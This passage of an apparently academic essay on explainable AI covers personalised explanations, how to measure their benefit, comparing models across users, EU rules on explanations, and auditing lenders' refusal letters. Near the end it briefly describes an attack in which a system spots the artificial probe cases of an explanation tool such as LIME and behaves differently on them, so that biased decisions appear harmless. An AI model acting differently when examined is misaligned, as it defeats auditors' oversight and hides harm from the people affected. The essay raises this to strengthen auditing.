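If users' ratings are an unreliable guide, a designer might instead measure the users and fit explanations to their traits. Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, describe a tutoring program that teaches students an algorithm and gives them hints when they seem not to be learning. One group of students could open explanations of why they had received a hint and how the program had chosen it, while another group got the hints alone. The first group trusted the hints more and found them more helpful. But the explanations did not affect all students alike:

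- Students who read well were less confused by the hints when they had explanations. Weaker readers were more confused.
- Students low in conscientiousness, the tendency to follow rules and instructions, learned more with explanations. Highly conscientious students learned less.
- Students with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort, paid more attention to the explanations.

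In one study, 71 people made one playlist with a music recommender that explained its suggestions and another with a version that didn't. People with a low need for cognition felt more confident about the playlist they had made with explanations.

Only the finding on conscientiousness is about what people learned. The others are about confusion, attention and confidence, and people can be confident about a playlist even when it is bad.

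Nimmo and colleagues looked for similar differences and found few. Gender and previous experience with AI predicted none of their four outcomes (engagement, trust, perceived understanding and actual understanding). Older participants scored lower on the test of actual understanding, by roughly 0.6 points out of 15 for every ten years of age, as did participants who were more open to new ideas. Eight traits and four outcomes make 32 statistical tests, of which one or two would come out significant by chance, so the weaker finding, on openness, needs repeating. Few participants knew much about AI, so the study can't rule out that experts and beginners need different explanations.

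### What counts as a benefit

Even a reliable difference between users doesn't show that they need different explanations. Suppose two equally large groups, experts and beginners, take a test after reading explanation A or explanation B. The table gives hypothetical average scores out of 100:

| Pattern | Experts: A / B | Beginners: A / B | Best single explanation | Best for each group | Benefit |
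|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups differ | 90 / 80 | 60 / 50 | A: 75 | 75 | 0 |
| The choice matters more to one group | 90 / 85 | 70 / 50 | A: 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The groups need different explanations | 80 / 90 | 70 / 50 | A: 75 | 80 | 5 |

Personalisation helps only in the last row, where the better explanation for one group is the worse one for the other. If m(g, e) is the average score of group g with explanation e, and the group makes up a share p(g) of all users, then

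benefit = Σ p(g) · maxₑ m(g, e) − maxₑ Σ p(g) · m(g, e).

In the first term, each group gets its own best explanation, and in the second, everyone gets the one with the highest overall average. The benefit can't be negative if we know the averages and assign everyone to the right group, but wrong guesses about who belongs to which group can cancel it, as they did with the clerks.

Nimmo and colleagues' finding about age can't show a benefit of this kind, because everybody saw the same type of explanation. A clearer one might have helped people of all ages. The finding about reading ability has a similar problem. Conati and colleagues suggest giving weaker readers less text and more figures, but good readers might prefer that too. In that case, the program would need a better explanation for everyone.

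Conscientiousness is a stronger candidate, since getting an explanation rather than none helped less conscientious students and hurt more conscientious ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large and explanations raise the first group's score by 10 points and lower the second's by 10. Explaining to everybody would then leave the average score unchanged, while explaining only to the less conscientious students would raise it by 5 points. The program would have to recognise these students, and in preliminary work Conati and colleagues could predict conscientiousness from students' actions with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. At that accuracy, the average gain would fall to 3.5 points. But the original study examined 11 traits, so the pattern may be due to chance, and someone should first check that it holds with new students.

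### Tailored explanations

Several recent systems write explanations for particular kinds of reader. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes one that explains medical predictions to machine-learning engineers, domain experts or non-technical users. It uses SHAP, LIME or Anchor (which produces if-then rules), and a language model writes up the result for the intended reader. A language model, rather than people, also filled in the satisfaction questionnaires, and Corrales and colleagues leave tests with human participants for later.

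Even on these simulated ratings, there was almost nothing to gain from matching the tool to the reader. For heart disease, the average ratings out of 5 were:

| | Engineers | Domain experts | Non-technical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| LIME | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Anchor | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Using SHAP for everyone gives an average rating of 3.87, and using the best tool for each group gives 3.90. For thyroid cancer, SHAP was best or tied for best in all three groups. The ratings don't show whether tailoring the wording helps, because no group rated a text written for everyone.

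In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and humans to AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. Five computer scientists read 72 of its explanations and guessed which of the three groups each was written for. They were right 49.8% of the time for plans about a building site and 62.4% of the time for plans about a farm, compared with 33% for random guessing. They did worst on explanations of the farm plans written for non-experts, at 23%.

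This shows that the system often changes its texts in ways a few outsiders can recognise, but not that the intended readers understand them better. A text could also suit its readers without anyone else being able to tell whom it was for.

In a second survey, 32 people rated an explanation for its detail, tone and format, said what style they would prefer, and rated a new version in that style. For the building site, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 26 stayed the same and 30 went down, even though people had asked for the new style. Most said that the new version helped them understand the plan better, but the survey didn't test whether it had. No group read a second explanation in a style they hadn't chosen, so some of the improvement may have come from reading about the same plan twice.

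User satisfaction is not enough to show that an explanation helps. *Learning from How Users Interpret* recounts a 2012 finding by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff that personalising a recommender's explanations could make users more satisfied while making their decisions worse.

### Six sentences in a different order

*Learning from How Users Interpret* comes closest to measuring a benefit of personalisation. First, 122 people wrote down what they made of four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan. From these texts, the researchers built a profile of how prominent each kind of information, such as price or availability, was for each person. The participants later read recommendations for four leisure events. Each recommendation came with six sentences, and only their order varied. The order followed the participant's own profile, another participant's profile or the average profile of all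 the others. In a fourth condition, a language model received the participant's own profile and the sentences, then chose the order.

Each participant saw one event in each condition. The sentences then disappeared, and the participant said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two test questions and rated their understanding.

| Basis for the order | Correct test answers | Agreed that they understood | Would accept |
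|---|---|---|---|
| own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| own profile, via a language model | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

The researchers used each profile once for its owner and once for another participant, so both conditions had the same set of orders. The 20-point gap between them therefore can't have arisen because some orders are clearer for everyone. It is good evidence that the same order suited some people better than others. The researchers also fixed the profiles before the test, so they couldn't pick whichever order happened to work for each person.

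It is less certain that personalisation beats the best single order. Six sentences have 720 possible orders, and using the average profile is one way to choose among them. The average profile did no better than the profile of another person picked at random. An order chosen because readers scored well with it might have done better, but it would have to beat the other participants' orders by about 20 points to remove personalisation's whole advantage.

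The gain is large for a change in the order of six short sentences that people read for about 40 seconds, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The participants came from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students. For one of the four events, the language model's order did better than the rule based on people's own profiles (78.3% against 73.4%). The sentences described the event, not the recommender's reasoning, so the test measured how well people understood and remembered facts about, say, a concert. It would take another experiment, using explanations of a model, to learn whether order matters as much there.

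In this experiment, unlike the one with plates of food, people's sense of understanding rose along with their test scores. Their willingness to accept the recommendation did not change significantly. The choice of whether to go to a concert had no right answer, so the study could not measure whether their decisions improved.

### Telling a good fit from luck

A researcher who looks for each user's best explanation will always find one, even if the choice of explanation makes no difference. Suppose every user has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly after either of two explanations. The researcher asks each user one question after each explanation and counts the better result as the personalised score. At least one answer is correct for 1 − 0.3² = 91% of users, so personalisation seems to raise scores by 21 percentage points. With ten questions per explanation, this illusory gain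 is still about 8 points.

Statisticians describe each score as a sum:

score = overall average + user + explanation + user × explanation + chance.

The fourth term is the *interaction* between user and explanation, which is how much better or worse this explanation works for this user than the user's general ability and the explanation's general quality would predict. With only one measurement of each user with each explanation, nobody can separate the interaction from chance. The following design could:

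1. Give every user each explanation several times, on different cases and in random order.
2. Split each user's results into two halves and work out, in each half, how much better the user did with A than with B. If the interaction is real, users who did better with A in one half will tend to do so in the other. Luck doesn't repeat in this way.
3. Use these results to choose the best explanation for each user and the best single explanation for everybody.
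4. Test both choices on new cases, assigning users at random to their own best explanation, the best single one, or another user's best.

The benefit of personalisation is how much better users do with their own best explanation than with the single explanation that works best overall. Giving users the explanation that works best for someone else tests whether the match between person and explanation matters. The questions should have known answers, and all the explanations should be equally faithful to the model. Otherwise a false but persuasive explanation might win, or one user might do better than another only because she received a more accurate explanation.

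A study has to be large to show whether an explanation's effect depends on the user. In a simple comparison of two explanations across two equally large groups of users, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. An experiment just big enough to show that explanations help on average will therefore usually be far too small to show whom they help most.

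Repeated testing also doesn't suit very small models. Once somebody has understood the two-condition loan rule, they can't learn anything more about it from a second explanation. The researcher would need either a different but about equally hard model for each explanation, or groups of similar people who each see only one explanation.

### Better feedback

Asking users what they think is still useful, because their comments can reveal needs that nobody had planned for. In early trials of the tutoring program, some students said they wanted explanations out of curiosity, so Conati and colleagues added measures of curiosity to the main study. Vázquez and colleagues found that readers kept confusing their lists with their bullet points, and discovered that the language model had been mixing numbers and bullets. One person who thought aloud about plates of food complained that with the ingredient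 lists "you can see what it's detecting but not why". A test score would have shown that the lists let errors through, but it wouldn't have given that reason.

A system can also learn from test answers or decisions instead of ratings, and it may then reach the opposite conclusion about the same users. In the food experiment, a system that learned from stated preferences would have chosen the ingredient lists, while one that counted how often people corrected the AI's mistakes would have chosen the similar plates. In the experiment with six sentences, a system that learned from test answers would have used people's own profiles. One that learned from acceptance would have had no good reason to use them, since they led to the lowest share of acceptances, though the difference was not significant.

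These kinds of feedback have their own problems. Test questions take up users' time, and an explanation can contain the answers to a known set of questions without helping anyone with a new case. It can take years to see how a decision turns out, as with a loan. A good outcome may also be due to luck or to what the user already knew, so the system still needs a comparison with users who decided without the explanation.

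A refused loan applicant gets only one letter, so the lender can't compare several explanations on her, but it can ask what she would change before applying again. If her application had two problems and she names only one, the letter has failed, even if she says it was clear. The lender can then tell her about the other problem before she reapplies.

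## Comparing and certifying models when users differ

A lender can ask a refused applicant what she would change before applying again, but a bank choosing between two models has to decide before any applicant has received a refusal letter. If a model's explainability varies between users, it isn't obvious what the bank should compare. Regulators have the same problem, because a certificate describes a product and can't list everyone who will use it.

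If one model leaves every user less uncertain than another model does, it is more explainable to all of them, and nobody has to weigh one user against another. The two models should also be about equally accurate, since a model that refuses everyone leaves no user uncertain. The bank has a harder choice when some users are less uncertain with one model and some with the other.

### Two models and three users

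Suppose model A leaves three users with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 bits of uncertainty about its yes/no predictions, while model B leaves each of them with 0.4. The bank could compare the models in several ways:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty | 0.37 bits | 0.40 bits | A |
| Worst-off user | 0.9 bits | 0.4 bits | B |
| Reference user, if like the first | 0.1 bits | 0.4 bits | A |
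| Reference user, if like the third | 0.9 bits | 0.4 bits | B |
| Users with less than 0.3 bits left | 2 of 3 | none | A |
| Users with less than 0.5 bits left | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |
| Separate scores | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | A for two users, B for one |

The average may look like the neutral choice, but it depends on who counts as a user. If a share p of all users are like the third and the rest are like the first two, model A leaves an average of

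0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.8p bits,

which is below 0.4 only if p is less than 37.5%. In a branch where half the clerks are like the third user, B has the better average.

Which model has the better average also depends on the unit. Suppose each user is equally uncertain about every case and always guesses the likelier prediction. Someone with 0.1 bits of uncertainty will guess wrong in about 1.3% of cases, someone with 0.4 bits in 7.9%, and someone with 0.9 bits in 31.6%. On average, the three users guess wrong in 11.4% of cases with model A and 7.9% with model B, so A is better on average in bits but worse in wrong guesses. Under the worst-off rule, B is better in either unit, because converting bits into wrong guesses doesn't change who is worst off.

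Which rule makes sense depends partly on who the users are. If they are clerks who check equal numbers of decisions, the bank may care mainly about the total number of mistakes, and it can move the third clerk to other work. If they are applicants, there is more reason to look at the worst-off, because an applicant can't pass her refusal on to somebody who understands it better. John Harsanyi and John Rawls disagreed in a similar way about how to judge a society. Both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who in that society they would be. Harsanyi argued for the highest average welfare, and Rawls for protecting the worst-off.

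The worst-off rule works badly when there are many users. Among 100,000 applicants there will probably be someone who can't follow any explanation of either model, and the two models would then tie, however much they differed for everyone else. The bank could instead compare the models by their scores for the worst-off group, or by the score that 95% of users match or beat, but it would have to choose the groups or the percentage.

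A reference user gives vendors one fixed standard to test against, much as courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. But the reference user may not resemble any actual user. In the loan example, suppose half the clerks have read the payslips and the other half have read the credit files, leaving each clerk with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. A reference clerk who had read both would have no uncertainty, and one who had read neither would have 0.811 bits.

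Reporting a separate score for each audience avoids this, and is enough for a buyer with only one audience. But a bank that must use the same model for clerks and applicants still has to decide whose score matters more.

Nothing about the two models can settle that. Two managers could agree on all six scores, and on every detail of how the models work, and still disagree because they have different values, with one caring more about the user who is nearly guessing. But the scores are factual, and once the bank has announced its rule, its unit and its population of users, anyone with the data can check which model wins.

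### Whose understanding the public rules require

Public bodies that write rules about explanations also have to decide whose understanding matters. In their four principles for the US standards institute, Phillips and colleagues judge an explanation's accuracy against the system and its meaningfulness against the recipient, but they are less consistent about who the recipient is. In their abstract, they require explanations to be understandable to "individual users". In the principle itself, they refer to "the intended consumer(s)", and much of their discussion is about groups such as developers and end users. A hospital could meet the group standard by testing a sample of nurses, even if one nurse didn't understand the explanation. The individual standard would be much harder to certify, especially because, as Phillips and colleagues note, what a person finds meaningful changes with experience.

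They therefore judge an explanation's meaningfulness mostly against a typical recipient, and its accuracy against the system. But they also want accuracy measures to allow for the level of detail, since a simple explanation may leave out nuances that only experts need. They suggest that a system may count as more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation, which fits separate scores better than a single average.

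Under ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a system is explainable if it lets "a given human audience" understand why it behaves as it does. Explainability is then a property of the system, but we can't tell whether a system has it until somebody names the audience. The specification sorts audiences by role, such as developer, auditor or "AI subject", so the test is whether a typical person in that role would understand.

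ISO/IEC are more permissive than Phillips and colleagues about accuracy. Under their definitions, an explanation can express either a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, though her arrears would also have been sufficient reason to refuse her. "You have arrears" would be a justification but not the rationale. ISO/IEC also allow explanations for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may help an applicant find something she can change, but it could also hide the postcode's role in the decision.

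European law seems stricter on this point. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered the case of CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

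A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

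According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but that an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

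The words "actually applied" appear to rule out a mere justification, so a lender that used all the freedom TS 6254 allows could break EU law. The explanation must cover the individual and what the system did with her data. It is less clear whose understanding sets the standard for the wording. The ruling refers to the person affected, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires "clear and plain language", particularly for children, which sounds more like a standard for typical readers. A company could perhaps defend a letter that most people would understand, though CK could reply that the right to an explanation was hers.

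Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives the right to the individual. It covers certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask an organisation for an explanation if it bases a decision on the output of such a system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could help an applicant refused by a clerk who had consulted a model, whereas the GDPR provisions in CK's case concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

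Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date may still hold. But the right it grants depends on the high-risk category, so it may be difficult to use before the rules for that category apply.

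Someone who has a right to an explanation can complain if she doesn't understand it, even if the average applicant understands hers perfectly. This makes the worst-off rule a natural choice for the letters a lender must send to applicants. It gives much less reason to use that rule for explanations given to the lender's own clerks.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose instead that qualified experts certify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to explain how it works inside. They agree that opacity depends on the person, since a model may be clear to its developers and opaque to a doctor. They treat systems adapted to particular users, and the technical study of models, as separate projects. Under their proposal a regulator would have something definite to test, and a bank would surely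 want those tests anyway. But CK couldn't have used a certificate that the credit assessments were usually right to find out which of her data had counted against her.

### What separate explanations cost

If each person has to understand the explanation, a lender could write a different one for each applicant. Suppose two sisters have identical files, each showing arrears and an irregular income. The lender refuses both, citing the arrears in one letter and the income in the other. Both letters are true and consistent, because either problem was enough for a refusal. But when the sisters compare letters, each will learn that the lender left out a reason it gave the other, and they may reasonably wonder what else it left out.

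Schneider and Handali suggest that fairness could mean giving everyone explanations of the same quality, for example equally faithful to the model and equally easy to understand. Identical letters can fall short of this standard, since a clerk who has already read the credit file learns nothing new from a letter about arrears. But people can compare wording much more easily than quality, so a fair system of tailored letters may still look unfair.

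Comparing letters can also reveal how the model works. Together, the sisters' letters identify both conditions of the lending rule. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together could expose a company's intellectual property even if no single one does. This is a risk for the lender, but comparing letters may be the only check that applicants can make for themselves.

Tailoring an explanation also requires information about the reader. Schneider and Handali note that this information can range from a harmless preference for one explanation method to something as sensitive as IQ. They count the extra effort for the reader as zero if the system already holds the data, for instance if the model was trained on it. But the lender would then be using data the applicant gave for one purpose to judge what she can understand.

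The GDPR defines *profiling* as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A program that estimates an applicant's reading ability to choose her letter seems to fit that definition. She might then want to know why she was given that particular explanation. The lender might also be tempted to use the estimate for other purposes. If a program can recognise conscientious students from their behaviour, as the tutoring research suggests, a lender could try to identify conscientious borrowers in the same way and use the result to set interest rates.

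If every refused applicant gets the same standard letter with a few blanks, an auditor can read the letter once and check how the lender fills in the blanks. If a program writes each letter separately, she can only read a sample. Suppose one letter in a hundred contains a serious error. A random sample of 100 letters will contain no errors about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 will contain none about 5% of the time. If the errors occur only in letters to a small group, such as people who need simplified language, she would do better to sample that group separately. The lender must then also show her the profiles so she can tell who belongs to the group.

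### One record behind many letters

The lender could reduce these problems by keeping one fixed record of each decision and requiring every letter to agree with it. For either sister, the record would contain her data, the version of the model, the refusal, and the results of changing her file:

| Change to the file | Result |
|---|---|
| none | refuse |
| clear the arrears only | refuse |
| make the income steady only | refuse |
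| do both | approve |

One sister could get a short letter and the other a technical one, but neither letter could include a promise that clearing the arrears would be enough. An auditor can rerun the model to check the record, then check the letters against the record. A program can do part of the letter checking, as PONTE does with its drafts.

This arrangement resembles the division in the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling, under which the person receives an account she can understand and an authority or court can see material that she may not. CK's case shows why the authority's access matters. The expert thought CK needed a year's worth of scores to verify her own, and those scores presumably belonged to other people. An authority could look at them without sending them to her.

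In one respect, a model is easier to audit than a loan officer. A lender that has kept the right version of a model can rerun its decision with a different file, which nobody can do with an officer's decision. The officer might also be sincere but wrong about her reasons for refusing a loan. Phillips and colleagues describe experiments on "choice blindness", in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made.

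However, the record is only as accurate as the method that produced it. The lender can list every possible change for the two-condition rule, but for a large network it has to choose which changes to try or rely on post-hoc tools that may be wrong. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a system detects the artificial cases that a tool such as LIME uses to probe it and treats them differently from real ones, which leads the tool to report harmless reasons for biased decisions. Every letter could match the record and still mislead its reader, so the auditor must also test the model the lender actually uses on real files.

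Even with a correct record, a letter can be accurate but selective unless somebody has decided which facts every letter must contain. Keeping the record can also make the privacy problem worse. To find out whether the lender gives some groups poorer explanations, the auditor needs to see the system's profile of each reader and the letter it sent as a result. The lender therefore has to store profiles that it might otherwise have deleted after sending the letter.

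The record also doesn't show whether anyone understood the letter. To find out, the auditor would have to test readers. If nine in ten refused applicants could name the changes they needed to make, she would still have to decide whether that was enough for the lender to pass.
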